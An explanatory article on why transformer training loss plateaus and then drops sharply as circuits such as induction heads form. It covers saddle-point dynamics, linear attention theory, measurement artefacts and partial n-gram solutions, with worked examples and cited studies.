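# Why training loss plateaus before circuits form abruptly in transformers

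## What is a loss plateau, and what has formed when it ends?

A loss plateau is a long stretch of training during which a neural network's error barely falls, followed by a sharp drop. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, show such plateaus on many small tasks. After the drop, researchers often find a circuit that was missing before. A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which lets a transformer continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text.

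### Training a transformer

A language model receives a text cut into tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy tasks, numbers) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training loss measures how poor those probabilities are. If the model assigned probability *q* to the correct token, the loss on that token is −ln *q*, in nats, and the training loss is the average over all tokens. The loss is zero for a certain and correct prediction and ln 17, about 2.83 nats, for an even guess among 17 possibilities.

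Gradient descent lowers the loss through many small adjustments to the model's parameters, written together as θ. The gradient ∇L(θ) is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so each step goes the other way:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. In practice the gradient comes from a batch, a small sample of training examples. In online training every batch is newly generated, so the model has no fixed set of examples to memorise. Its training loss therefore also measures how well it does on unseen data.

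In a transformer, each position in the text has a vector of numbers called its hidden state. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the network as a series of layers that read from these vectors and add their results back, and calls the running sum the residual stream. The stream starts as an encoding of the token (and usually of its position), and whatever one layer adds is available to all later ones. The layers are made up of attention heads, which move information from one position to another, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which transform each position separately.

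An attention head computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The dot product of the query at one position with the key at an earlier one gives a score. The scores, usually normalised with softmax, form the attention pattern, which is the set of weights with which the head, at each position, reads from other positions. The head then adds up the values with those weights and writes the result into the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues stress that the learned weights that determine where a head reads are separate from those that determine what it copies from there.

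### The induction circuit

When a model predicts the token that follows A B … A, the sequence suggests B, whatever tokens A and B are. The circuit that makes this prediction has two parts.

A previous-token head at the position of B reads from the position before it and adds information about that token to B's hidden state, which then encodes both "B" and "preceded by A". In a later layer, an induction head acts at the second A. Its query matches keys that encode "preceded by A", so it attends to B's position, copies B, and raises the probability of B as the next token.

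The order of the layers is essential because, before any attention has taken place, the hidden state at B contains nothing about its neighbour, so no key computed from it could match. Heads in the same layer run in parallel on the same input, so they cannot use each other's output. According to Elhage and colleagues, a transformer with a single attention layer has only cruder rules about particular triples of tokens, learned from the training data, such as a raised chance of C after B if A occurred somewhere earlier. The induction circuit works even on repeated strings of random tokens, for which no such rule could exist.

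The question of why circuits form so abruptly owes much to *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, a 2022 study by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They analysed 34 transformers throughout training, comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th to measure how much the model gains from more preceding text. Early in training the gain was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there, in models of very different sizes. Induction heads appeared in the same window, and the loss briefly fell faster, producing a small bump in the loss curve. No scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with the bump. Models with one layer showed none of these changes.

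The new circuit made some predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, where "Dursley" has twice followed "Mrs", the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter".

The overall loss of these language models was falling steadily before the bump, rather than sitting on a plateau, because text offers plenty to learn besides repetition. Only the benefit from context stayed low. Olsson and colleagues also warn that they had only about 15 snapshots of each large model, and that a common cause, such as the layers becoming able to build on each other, might have produced both the heads and the improvement. The plateau is clear in a minimal task that requires induction without the rest of language. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trains transformers on such a task and finds that the loss stays flat, drops, and then flattens again. Scores for previous-token and induction behaviour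 stay near their random baselines at first and climb to almost 1 exactly when the loss drops.

### A plateau on a sum

An even simpler case comes from Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, who trained a transformer on what they call the moving-window sum. The model receives 16 random numbers between 1 and 16, then a separator, and must produce 16 outputs. The first output copies the first input. Every other output is the sum of two neighbouring inputs, modulo 17 (that is, the remainder after division by 17):

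y₁ = x₁, and yᵢ = (xᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ) mod 17 for i ≥ 2

With four inputs instead of 16, say 5, 9, 14, 3, the outputs are:

- 5, a copy
- 5 + 9 = 14
- 9 + 14 = 23, which leaves 6
- 14 + 3 = 17, which leaves 0

The model has one layer with one attention head, followed by an MLP. One layer is enough because the positions of the relevant inputs don't depend on their values. For the third output, for example, the head must always read from the second and third inputs. Gopalani and Hu used linear attention, which uses the attention scores without applying a softmax. Earlier work had attributed weak gradients to softmax, and they wanted to rule it out as the cause of the plateau. They trained the model online, with 256 new sequences at each step.

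The loss falls at first, barely moves between about step 50 and step 150, then drops quickly to its optimum while accuracy rises sharply. The optimum is well above zero because nearly half of the predicted tokens are random inputs, each of which has a loss of about ln 16, or 2.77 nats, however good the model becomes. The model gets the first output right early on because it only requires copying, but it can't yet compute the sums. Before the drop, the attention pattern has no readable structure. Afterward, the head attends mainly to the inputs needed for each output.

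Little of this depends on the particular set-up. Gopalani and Hu saw the same abruptness with two, four and six layers, with several heads, and with plain gradient descent instead of Adam, their usual optimizer, which rescales the step for each parameter. Restoring the softmax made the plateau longer, so softmax may well worsen the problem, but it can't be the only cause because the plateau also occurs without it.

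### How a plateau differs from grokking

Grokking is easy to confuse with a loss plateau because it also involves a long wait and then a sudden improvement. In grokking, the model trains repeatedly on a fixed set of examples. Its training loss falls early because it memorises them, while its loss on unseen examples stays high for a long time and then drops sharply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, gives the usual explanation that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete, and that weight decay, a training penalty on large parameters, favours the generalising one because it is more efficient.

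Theories of grokking explain why a model that already fits its training data takes so long to generalise. They can't explain the plateau on the moving-window sum, where the model makes little progress in fitting the data and the training loss itself stays flat. The model also sees fresh data at every step, so it has nothing to memorise, and Gopalani and Hu applied no weight decay.

### Abruptness that comes from the measurement

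Some sudden jumps come from how a test is scored. Suppose a model gets each of 16 outputs right with probability 0.8, independently, and the test gives credit only if all 16 are right. The model will pass about 3% of the time. If the probability per output rises to 0.9, it will pass 19% of the time, and at 0.99, 85%. Steady progress on each output therefore looks like a sudden jump in the pass rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts the well-known version of this objection, which Schaeffer and colleagues made in 2023 about abilities that seem to appear suddenly as models grow larger. They argued that accuracy jumps while the underlying loss improves smoothly.

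The objection is right about some cases but does not explain the others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored saved checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, using the probability of the correct answer and a squared-error score instead of right-or-wrong marks. Performance still improved only once the pre-training loss had fallen below a certain threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared many training runs that differed only in their seed, which sets the random initial weights and data order. On an addition task, the runs fell into two clusters even when scored on a continuous measure, the largest loss on any single token of the answer. That result concerns differences between runs and is weak evidence about a jump within one run. The objection fails more directly for the moving-window sum, because there the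 loss itself drops, and the loss has no pass mark.

Averaging, by contrast, hides jumps. If a model learns a hundred skills, each abruptly but at a different time, its average loss falls gradually. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for these hidden jumps by splitting each change in the loss by training example and by direction of movement in parameter space. In a model learning to add three-digit numbers, grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated the digit positions. Grouping them by the split curves also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

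*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports a related observation about the language model BERT. When the experimenters suppressed the model's syntactic attention structure, its validation loss declined smoothly, even though the model was going through a series of breakthroughs, first with long contexts and then with shorter ones.

Averaging loss curves over seeds also smooths out abrupt drops. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), each output token depends on the inputs through one row of a matrix that the model must learn. Each drop in the loss corresponded to the model learning a single row, and different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times. Averaging many such runs would produce a slope that no individual run followed. A smooth curve is therefore weak evidence of gradual learning, and a jagged curve is good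 evidence of abrupt learning only if the score is continuous.

### What an explanation has to account for

An explanation of the plateau has to cover why the loss is flat, why it drops suddenly, and why it drops when it does. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others.

Flatness is the easiest to state precisely. To first order, a step of gradient descent changes the loss by −η‖∇L‖², the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient. If the steps are small and the loss hardly moves, the gradient must be small. The thing to explain is what keeps it small at a point where a far better solution exists. (Under Adam the relation is looser, but the plateau occurs without Adam as well.)

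If the gradient stayed small, the loss would only ever fall slowly, so a sudden drop requires something that makes improvement speed up as it proceeds. No single component needs to change abruptly. Barez and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which many heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their combined effect produced the sharp fall in the loss.

Timing is the hardest of the three to explain, because plateaus vary so much in length. Gopalani and Hu found a much shorter plateau when the model only had to reverse its input than when it had to add. On the matrix task in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, the plateau lengthened multiplicatively with the size of the state the model had to track. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, poor training choices changed when the loss dropped, made the drop less abrupt, or prevented it.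 A theory that predicts a plateau but not its length does not yet explain any of these differences.

While the loss is flat, the attention pattern changes, the model's outputs become repetitive, and its hidden states become nearly parallel. Any of these could be a cause of the delay or a by-product of it. Closer observation will not settle which, so researchers need to change one feature during training, leave the rest alone, and see whether the plateau becomes longer or shorter. The evidence for a cause is stronger if pushing the feature the other way has the opposite effect, and if comparable changes to other parts of the model do little. The intervention must also not supply the solution directly, since that would shorten any plateau. Removing an attention head from a trained model shows that the model now relies on the head, but as Barez and colleagues point out, it does not show that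 the head's formation produced the ability.

Olsson and colleagues ran an early experiment of the more informative kind. They altered the transformer so that each head's key at a position could blend in the key from the position before:

kⱼ ← σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The change builds the previous-token head's function into the architecture, so a single layer can perform induction. One-layer models, which had never shown in-context learning before, then developed it, and deeper models developed it earlier. This is good evidence that the timing of the transition depends partly on having to build the previous-token step, but it doesn't explain why building that step takes so long in an ordinary transformer.

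## Does training stall because the model is near a saddle point?

One explanation for the small gradient is that the parameters lie close to a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The gradient is also zero at a local minimum, but no small change to the parameters lowers the loss there, so gradient descent stays. Near a saddle point, gradient descent only slows down, and the loss hardly moves until the parameters have drifted far enough in a downhill direction. Then the loss falls quickly.

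A model with two weights is enough to show how a saddle point arises. Suppose the model outputs the product *ab* and the correct output is 1, with loss ½(1 − *ab*)². The derivative with respect to *a* is −*b*(1 − *ab*), and the derivative with respect to *b* is −*a*(1 − *ab*). Both are zero when *a* = *b* = 0, because changing either weight alone leaves the product at zero and the loss at ½. This point is a saddle because raising both weights slightly lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

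### How a product of small weights produces a plateau

Now let the model multiply L weights, all starting at w = 0.01, with the target still 1. Equal weights receive equal gradients and therefore stay equal, so a single equation describes them all:

dw/dt = (1 − wᴸ) wᴸ⁻¹

Time here is continuous, an idealisation called gradient flow. One unit corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent, or 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001. While w is small the bracket is almost exactly 1, and w grows at a rate of about wᴸ⁻¹. Ignoring the bracket gives the time that the weights need to grow from 0.01 to 1:

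| Number of factors | Early growth rate | Time to escape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 1 |
| 2 | w | ln 100, or 4.6 |
| 3 | w² | 99 |
| 4 | w³ | about 5,000 |

With one factor there is no saddle and no delay. With two, each weight w grows exponentially. With three, w is roughly 1/(100 − t), which rises slowly for most of the wait and then rapidly. At t = 90 each weight has grown tenfold, to 0.1, but the product of the three is only 0.001 and the loss has fallen by 0.2%. Between t = 98 and t = 99.5 the loss drops from about 80% of its starting value to about 9%.

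The same multiplication explains both the plateau and the sudden drop in loss. Each weight's gradient contains the product of all the other weights, so the gradient is tiny while those weights are tiny, and growth in any weight speeds up the rest. Smaller starting weights make the plateau longer. Starting at 0.001 instead of 0.01 increases its length only from 4.6 to 6.9 with two factors, but from about 100 to about 1,000 with three.

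The number of factors also changes the shape of the saddle. With two factors, the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) at the origin has a negative eigenvalue, so the loss curves downward along the direction in which both weights grow. With three or more, the Hessian there is zero. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, call such saddles degenerate and warn that Hessian-based analysis can miss them.

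### From one saddle to the next

Researchers first worked out this behaviour in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by several weight matrices with no activation function in between. Such a network can only compute a linear function, but its training is nonlinear because its parameters are multiplied together. As Rawal and DeWeese recount, Saxe and colleagues showed in 2014 that these networks go through long plateaus and sharp transitions. The relation between inputs and targets splits into components, and the strength of each component determines when the network learns it.

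Each component behaves roughly like a separate product of small weights. The strongest grows first. When it stops growing, the gradient is small again because the weights in the other components are still close to zero. The network has reached another saddle, with a lower loss than the last. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023) describes the resulting loss curve as piecewise constant, with very little progress for some time before the network suddenly learns a new feature. This pattern is called saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

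Whether training follows this pattern depends on the starting point. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), by Jacot and colleagues, compares the distance from the initial weights to the nearest saddle with the distance to the nearest global minimum. If wide networks start with large enough weights, a global minimum is close by, every saddle is far away, and the saddles play no part. If they start with very small weights, the saddle at the origin is much closer than any solution. Gradient flow then leaves the origin along a path on which the network behaves as though it had a single neuron per layer, and arrives at a second saddle where the network's overall matrix has rank 1. (The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in which it acts.)

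Rawal and DeWeese studied how much of this holds in nonlinear networks, using fully connected networks with smooth activation functions. The first r layers start at a small scale ε and the rest start at ordinary size. The time to escape the first saddle is constant for r = 1, proportional to ln(1/ε) for r = 2, and proportional to ε^−(r−2) for r ≥ 3. These are the laws in the table above, with the number of small layers replacing the number of factors. Total depth and width affect only the constant in front. To test the formula, they fixed that constant for each r from 1 to 6 using a single initial scale, then predicted the escape times at other scales. The predictions closely matched the simulations.

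The constant also includes Γ, the strength of the linear correlation between the inputs and the target. The escape time is inversely proportional to Γ, which may help explain why some tasks have longer plateaus than others. Rawal and DeWeese varied Γ by building the target from two features and rotating them against each other until their correlations partly cancelled. Each feature was as strong as before, but the escape slowed by the predicted factor. The formula also held when the inputs came from two standard image collections, MNIST and CIFAR-10.

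If Γ is zero, the theory supports only the expectation that any escape must happen on a different timescale. The moving-window sum is close to this case, because knowing only one of the two numbers in a sum rules out just one of the 17 possible answers. A network near the origin can respond to inputs only one at a time, so it receives almost no signal about the sums. The copied first output gives a strong signal, which is consistent with the model learning it early. But the theorem covers fully connected networks with a single numerical output, so it can't be applied directly to the transformer.

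### Attention as a product of matrices

An attention head's scores depend on the product of its query and key matrices, and what it writes into the residual stream also depends on the product of its value and output matrices. If all four matrices start small, the origin should be a saddle for the head as well.

Boix-Adserà, Littwin and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn through gradual rank increase*, proved this for a simplified transformer in which only the attention weights change and all of the attention matrices are diagonal, meaning that their entries off the diagonal are fixed at zero. Each remaining entry then belongs to a pair, *u* and *v*, that affects the output only through the product *uv*. While the weights are tiny, the sum of the two grows exponentially:

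uᵢ + vᵢ ≈ (uᵢ(0) + vᵢ(0)) · exp(gᵢt)

The rate gᵢ depends on how much the loss would improve if that pair were active. If the weights start at scale α, the fastest pair takes a time proportional to ln(1/α) to reach ordinary size. The other pairs are still negligible then, because exponential growth turns a modest difference in rate into a large difference in size. The loss then drops in a time that doesn't depend on α, the parameters settle near a new stationary point, and the next-fastest pair grows. Each stage raises the rank of one product of attention matrices, in one head, by at most one.

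The authors then dropped the simplifications and trained vision transformers, which read an image as a sequence of patches, and the language model GPT-2. They measured how the attention matrices had changed since initialisation and found that the effective rank of this change rose gradually and stayed low compared with that of the initial matrices. In the vision transformers, the effect was visible at the default initialisation scale and stronger at smaller scales. The pattern is real in practical models, but it is weaker evidence than the theorem suggests, because rank could rise gradually either as training moves from saddle to saddle or as several directions grow at overlapping times without any plateau.

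*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh et al., 2025) studies a simpler task, which removes the need for diagonal matrices. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs, (x₁, y₁), (x₂, y₂) and so on, where y is a weighted sum of the D coordinates of x. The weights change between sequences, so the model has to infer them from the example pairs to predict the output for a new input. The model has one layer of linear attention.

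They compared two ways of writing the same layer. In the merged version, each head has a single matrix U in place of separate query and key matrices. In the separate version, each head has one key vector k and one query vector q. With β standing for the average of yx over the examples in the sequence, a head contributes:

- merged: v · βᵀUx
- separate: v · (βᵀk)(qᵀx)

The merged head is a product of two trainable factors, v and U, and the separate head is a product of three. With at least D heads, the two versions can represent the same functions, and training takes both to the same solution, but by different routes. The merged version has two kinds of stationary point, the unstable one at zero and the optimum, so its loss plateaus once and then drops once. The separate version has stationary points corresponding to 2ᴰ different functions. When it starts from small weights, training visits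 D + 1 of these points in a fixed order, and the loss drops D times.

In each of those drops, one head grows while the rest stay almost unchanged, with its key and query aligning to a direction in which the inputs vary. If the variance in that direction is λ, the head's value weight follows, up to a constant c and the unit of time:

dv/dt = λ²v² − cv⁵

Multiplying out the equation for three equal weights gives w² − w⁵, which is the same expression with λ and c set to 1. The model learns directions with more variance first, because the time to learn a direction scales with 1/λ².

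The theory also predicts that, for long sequences, the loss at each plateau equals the total variance of the directions not yet learned. With variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the plateaus should lie near 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with these variances and sequences of 31 examples, and the plateaus matched the predictions after a correction for the finite sequence length.

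Real attention heads have many key and query directions, which also affects the number of plateaus. For inputs with eight coordinates, Zhang and colleagues found eight conspicuous plateaus when each head had one key–query pair, four when it had two, and two when it had four. All the pairs in a head share one value weight. The model learns the first pair slowly because this weight has to grow from near zero. Once the weight has grown, it amplifies the gradients of the other pairs, so the model learns them with little or no delay. The difference between the merged and separate versions persisted in simulations with softmax attention, which the analysis doesn't cover.

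Work on fully connected networks gives some support to the finding that the merged version has a single drop in loss. Rawal and DeWeese prove that when such a network has one numerical output and learns a target with several features, all the features grow together in fixed proportions as the network leaves the first saddle. Zhang and colleagues show that the merged layer is equivalent to a two-layer network of this kind. Small initial weights therefore do not always produce a staircase of drops, and whether they do depends on how the parameters are connected.

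### Why attention may start late

Both analyses leave out the embeddings, the learned vectors that represent the tokens. In *Focus and Dilution*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) included them in a one-layer transformer with softmax attention. They trained it on artificial text in which each token repeats the previous one with probability λ (unrelated to the variance above) and otherwise comes from a fixed distribution with one common token and several rare ones. The best prediction therefore depends on the current token, which the model needs attention to pick out.

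All parameters start at a small scale ε. The outer weights (the embeddings and the output matrix) affect the loss through a product of two factors, even if attention only averages over the sequence. They grow exponentially and align along a single direction determined by the token frequencies. Meanwhile, the query and key matrices barely move, because the gradient of each has the other matrix, the embeddings and the output matrix as factors, all of them near zero.

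The outer weights stop growing when the model predicts every token with its overall frequency, whatever the context. This second stationary point is stable with respect to the outer weights alone, but for the attention weights it is a saddle with a single growing direction. The query and key matrices now each grow in proportion to the other, as in the two-factor case, so there is another wait proportional to ln(1/ε). The growth rate is also proportional to λ, so the wait is shorter if the current token is more informative.

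Once attention grows, it favours the common token in every context, which Chen and colleagues call focus. The growing attention then pushes the common token's embedding one way and the rare tokens' embeddings the other, and the preference weakens again (dilution). If the rare tokens were all equally frequent, the process could end at a degenerate point where nothing pushes the model to tell them apart. A small difference δ in their frequencies creates a direction along which small deviations from that point grow at a rate proportional to δ, so halving the difference should roughly double the time needed to leave it.

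In a simulation with token frequencies of 0.75, 0.19, 0.05 and 0.01, the outer weights collapsed to a single direction first, while the query and key matrices kept their random initial structure. The loss then fell sharply as the query and key matrices aligned too. Attention to the most common token rose between steps 350 and 550 and declined afterward for the other tokens. The cycle later repeated for the next most common token. Chen and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall of attention to words such as "the" when they trained the same simplified model on Wikipedia articles and on short children's stories. Those runs support the predicted sequence more than the claim that saddles cause it, since a preference for frequent words early in training has other possible explanations.

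### From the proofs to ordinary transformers

Gopalani and Hu object that the saddle-to-saddle results for transformers assume diagonal attention and an initial scale that shrinks to zero. Boix-Adserà and colleagues do assume diagonal matrices, but the linear-attention results and *Focus and Dilution* do not. All of them assume the shrinking initial scale. The linear-attention theory is also limited to one layer without softmax, and *Focus and Dilution* to one layer with one head and no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation rescales hidden states to a standard size, which may remove some of the smallness the argument depends on. The theorem on gradual rank increase also excludes losses like the −ln *q* of language models, because the weights may grow forever instead of settling at a stationary point.

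The saddle-point explanation depends most on the assumption that initial weights are small. When Zhang and colleagues increased the initial scale, every plateau became shorter, and at the largest scale the loss decayed without any plateau. They note that intermediate scales gave loss curves that mixed both shapes, and that practical models often start between the two extremes. Even for fully connected networks, the theory is incomplete. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists formal results only for linear networks and certain two-layer nonlinear ones, and describes saddle-to-saddle dynamics over all of training in deeper networks as an open problem. In their survey, Barez and colleagues likewise say that the connection between these dynamics and the specialisation of attention heads is not fully established in realistic transformers.

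Another objection to the saddle explanation is that real training is noisy, and noise can push parameters off a saddle. Rawal and DeWeese summarise earlier results showing that gradient descent from random starting weights almost never gets stuck for good at a saddle with downward curvature, but that without noise it can take exponentially long to pass through a series of them. Random perturbations make the escape efficient when the saddle has downward curvature, but with three or more small factors, the saddle at the origin has none. Batch noise also helps little there, because each example's gradient contains the same product of small weights, so the noise shrinks along with the signal. This may be why Rawal and DeWeese's predictions still held when they replaced gradient flow with stochastic gradient descent.

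A harder problem for the theory is that the loss on the moving-window sum also plateaus under Adam. Adam divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a gradient that is tiny but always points the same way still produces a full-sized step. The three equal weights would therefore climb from 0.01 to 1 at a nearly constant speed, as would two or four weights. A third of the way there, the loss would already be down by 7%, compared with 0.2% after nine-tenths of the wait under gradient flow.

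A small gradient therefore can't fully explain the plateau. Something must also keep Adam's steps from adding up, most likely variation in the gradient between batches. If the signal is weak compared with this variation, the steps largely cancel, however much Adam enlarges them. The plateau would then have less to do with the size of the weights and more to do with the weak signal, which is especially weak in the moving-window sum.

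The evidence from ordinary transformers is mostly indirect. Boix-Adserà and colleagues measured ranks. In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2026) used rank and the stability of the weights' main directions, two measures suggested by a solvable linear model, to explain the sudden appearance of in-context learning in attention-only networks. Neither measure shows that the parameters were close to a stationary point during the plateau. Measuring the gradient wouldn't settle the question, because a flat loss already implies a small gradient. A more informative test would be to look for directions of downward curvature during the plateau and check whether the parameters later leave along them. This test could still miss a degenerate saddle, so finding no downward curvature wouldn't rule out a saddle point.

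### Predictions that set the saddle account apart

The saddle account implies that the length of the plateau depends on the initial scale of the weights, even when the task and the final solution are fixed. If the model multiplies two small weight factors together, each tenfold reduction in scale should lengthen the plateau by a constant amount, and if it multiplies three, each reduction should make the plateau ten times longer. An explanation based only on task difficulty predicts neither pattern, although it can, like any theory of the plateau, account for a flat stretch followed by a drop. The simulations of linear attention and fully connected networks show the dependence on scale. To test for it on the moving-window sum, one could vary only the initial scale and record when the loss drops, preferably using plain gradient descent because Adam alters the predicted law. Larger initial weights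 also change the starting attention pattern, so a difference in timing might not be due to the saddle alone.

Comparing the merged and separate versions of linear attention is cleaner because they share the task, the data and the final solution. The merged version has a single drop in loss, while the separate version has several, so the task alone can't explain the plateaus, at least in this setting.

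The height of a plateau is less useful for telling explanations apart. At each saddle after the first, the model has already learned a simpler rule that works to some extent. In linear attention, it performs regression using only the input directions learned so far. In *Focus and Dilution*, it predicts tokens by their overall frequency. The loss would therefore stall at exactly the level of a simpler rule if the saddle account were right, but also if the simpler rule itself were holding back the full solution.

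## Do easier partial solutions delay the full one?

During a plateau, a model has often already learned a partial solution, a simpler rule that gets part of the task right. Something else may be delaying the full solution, in which case removing the rule would not shorten the plateau. Alternatively, the rule itself may slow learning by eliminating the gradient signal that would have built the full solution, and the model would then learn faster without it. Researchers have to add or remove the rule to tell these possibilities apart.

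### What models get right during the plateau

Gopalani and Hu looked for partial solutions on several tasks besides the moving-window sum:

| Task | What the model gets right on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Moving-window sum | The first output, a copy of the first input |
| Running total of the inputs, modulo 17 | The first output, again a copy |
| Adding two numbers of up to four digits | The final carry, 0 or 1 |
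| Reordering 16 tokens by a permutation given in the sequence | The right tokens, in the wrong order |

In the addition task, the model writes the sum backwards, so the final carry comes last. It is still the easy part, because the leading digits of the two numbers determine it unless they add up to exactly 9. In the reordering task, the model can produce the right set of tokens by copying them from the input, but to put them in the right order it must look up each position in the permutation.

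Learning the first output of the moving-window sum probably removes little gradient signal, because getting it right does nothing to reduce the error on the other 15 outputs. It could still interfere with learning them, since all the outputs share the same weights. A wrong permutation is a more plausible obstacle because it already achieves some of the possible improvement on every output. Gopalani and Hu recorded what the models learned early, but they did not test what happens when the easy part is missing. One could test this on the moving-window sum by leaving the first output out of the loss.

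A plateau can apparently occur without a partial solution of this kind. The models trained to copy or reverse a sequence produced only repetitive output during their short plateaus.

### From counting tokens to counting pairs

The question is easier to study when a simple rule and a better one compete to predict the same token. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2024) uses sequences from Markov chains, in which the probability of the next token depends only on the current one. Each training sequence comes from a new chain with randomly drawn probabilities, so the model has to infer them from the sequence.

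Suppose a chain has two tokens, A and B, and the next token is A with probability 0.9 after A and 0.3 after B. In the long run, 75% of the tokens are A. A unigram predictor counts how often each token has occurred in the sequence, so it gives A a probability of about 75% every time. A bigram predictor counts only what came after earlier occurrences of the current token, so it gives A about 90% after A and 30% after B. Bigram prediction requires an induction circuit whose induction head averages over all earlier matches.

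The researchers trained two-layer transformers without MLPs on sequences of 100 tokens. The models began with uniform predictions. Their loss dropped quickly to the level of the unigram predictor, improved only slightly for a long time, and then dropped again to near the optimum. To check that the models were using unigram counts, the researchers measured the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the models' predictions and those of the unigram and bigram rules. On the plateau, the models' predictions were much closer to the unigram rule. Around the second drop, they shifted towards the bigram rule.

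Training runs with ten different seeds went through the same stages, though not at exactly the same times. When the next token depended on the previous two, there were four stages, from uniform predictions through unigrams and bigrams to trigrams. One-layer transformers stayed at the unigram level even when trained eight times longer. These observations establish where training plateaus, but not whether learning the unigram rule prolongs the plateau.

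### Why the gradient vanishes at a simpler rule

*Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (Varre, Yüce and Flammarion, 2025) studies a more general version of the task. In an in-context n-gram task, the next token depends on the previous n − 1 tokens, with probabilities that change from sequence to sequence. The Markov chains above are the case n = 2. A k-gram predictor finds earlier occurrences of the last k − 1 tokens and counts which tokens followed them.

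After the sequence C A B B A A C A, for example:

- the unigram predictor gives A a probability of 1/2, and B and C 1/4 each
- the bigram predictor looks at what followed the earlier As and gives each token 1/3
- the trigram predictor looks at what followed the earlier "C A" and predicts B

When Varre and colleagues trained a transformer on 4-grams, the plateaus in its loss lined up with the losses of the simpler k-gram predictors. They explain this with a formula for the gradient. For a sequence x, let p(x) be the true probabilities of the next token and p_θ(x) the model's predictions. Then for any parameter θᵢ:

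∂L/∂θᵢ = E ⟨p_θ(x) − p(x), ∂ log p_θ(x)/∂θᵢ⟩

Here E is the average over sequences, and the angle brackets multiply the two quantities for each possible next token and add up the results. The first quantity is the prediction error. The second is the sensitivity of the (log) prediction to the parameter. The gradient is zero if two conditions hold:

- The sensitivity depends only on the last k − 1 tokens and on the probabilities that generated the sequence, for every parameter.
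- The model predicts the correct probabilities given those k − 1 tokens.

Suppose that B follows A with probability 0.8 if the token before A was C, and 0.4 if it was D, and that both cases are equally common. A bigram predictor gives B a probability of 0.6 in both cases, which is 0.2 too low after C and 0.2 too high after D. The model can improve only by telling the cases apart. But if a small change to any parameter shifts the prediction equally in both cases, the gain in one cancels the loss in the other, and the gradient doesn't indicate how to start separating them.

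Varre and colleagues constructed weights for a simplified two-layer transformer that meet these conditions in a limit. Each first-layer head reads from one earlier position, and the second layer attends to places with the same recent history. In the k-gram version, the heads that would read further back write nothing, and the second layer does not use their output. Activating such a head has no effect unless the second layer also starts to use its output, and vice versa. This is the same obstacle as in the saddle of the two-weight model *ab*.

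The gradient vanishes completely only for infinitely long sequences and infinitely large attention weights, so in practice these points are only near-stationary. The result describes the shape of the loss and does not predict whether a model will reach such a point during training or how long it will stay there.

They also trained the simplified transformer on trigrams, with a vocabulary of five tokens, sequences of 32 tokens and two heads in the first layer. The heads first attended evenly to all earlier tokens. On the bigram plateau, both read from the previous token. Then one head shifted to the token two positions back, and the loss dropped. This agrees with the theory, which also allows several heads to read from the same position. But the experiment is far from the infinite limit. Five tokens can form 25 pairs, so a given pair occurs only about once in a sequence. Varre and colleagues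 acknowledge that it is unclear which predictor a transformer learns from sequences of finite length, even at the end of training. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) addresses that question, again mainly for a simplified two-layer model.

The stationarity result explains well why a model would plateau at a simpler rule. It shows that the gradient is small there, but not that learning the rule made it small. A model with very small weights can have an equally small gradient before it has learned anything, so a model that never learned the bigram rule might not have learned trigrams any sooner.

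### Making the unigram rule useless

Edelman and colleagues tested for an active delay by changing the training data. Their chains had two tokens, which can again be called A and B. Let *a* be the probability that A follows A, and *b* the probability that A follows B. They drew *a* at random between 0 and 1, then drew *b* from within 0.2 of

a + p(1 − 2a)

and cut off any value below 0 or above 1. Half the time they swapped *a* and *b*. The setting p controls how useful the unigram rule is. At p = 0, *b* is close to *a*, so the next token hardly depends on the current one and unigram counts are almost optimal. At p = 1, *b* is close to 1 − *a*. Both tokens are then about equally common, and unigram counts are little better than a uniform guess.

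The researchers trained transformers at different settings and tested all of them on the original distribution of chains. Models trained on data with no unigram signal learned "much faster", without a long plateau at the unigram level. The researchers don't quantify the speed-up. Since the test data were the same for every model, the lower loss can't simply mean that the new training data were easier to predict.

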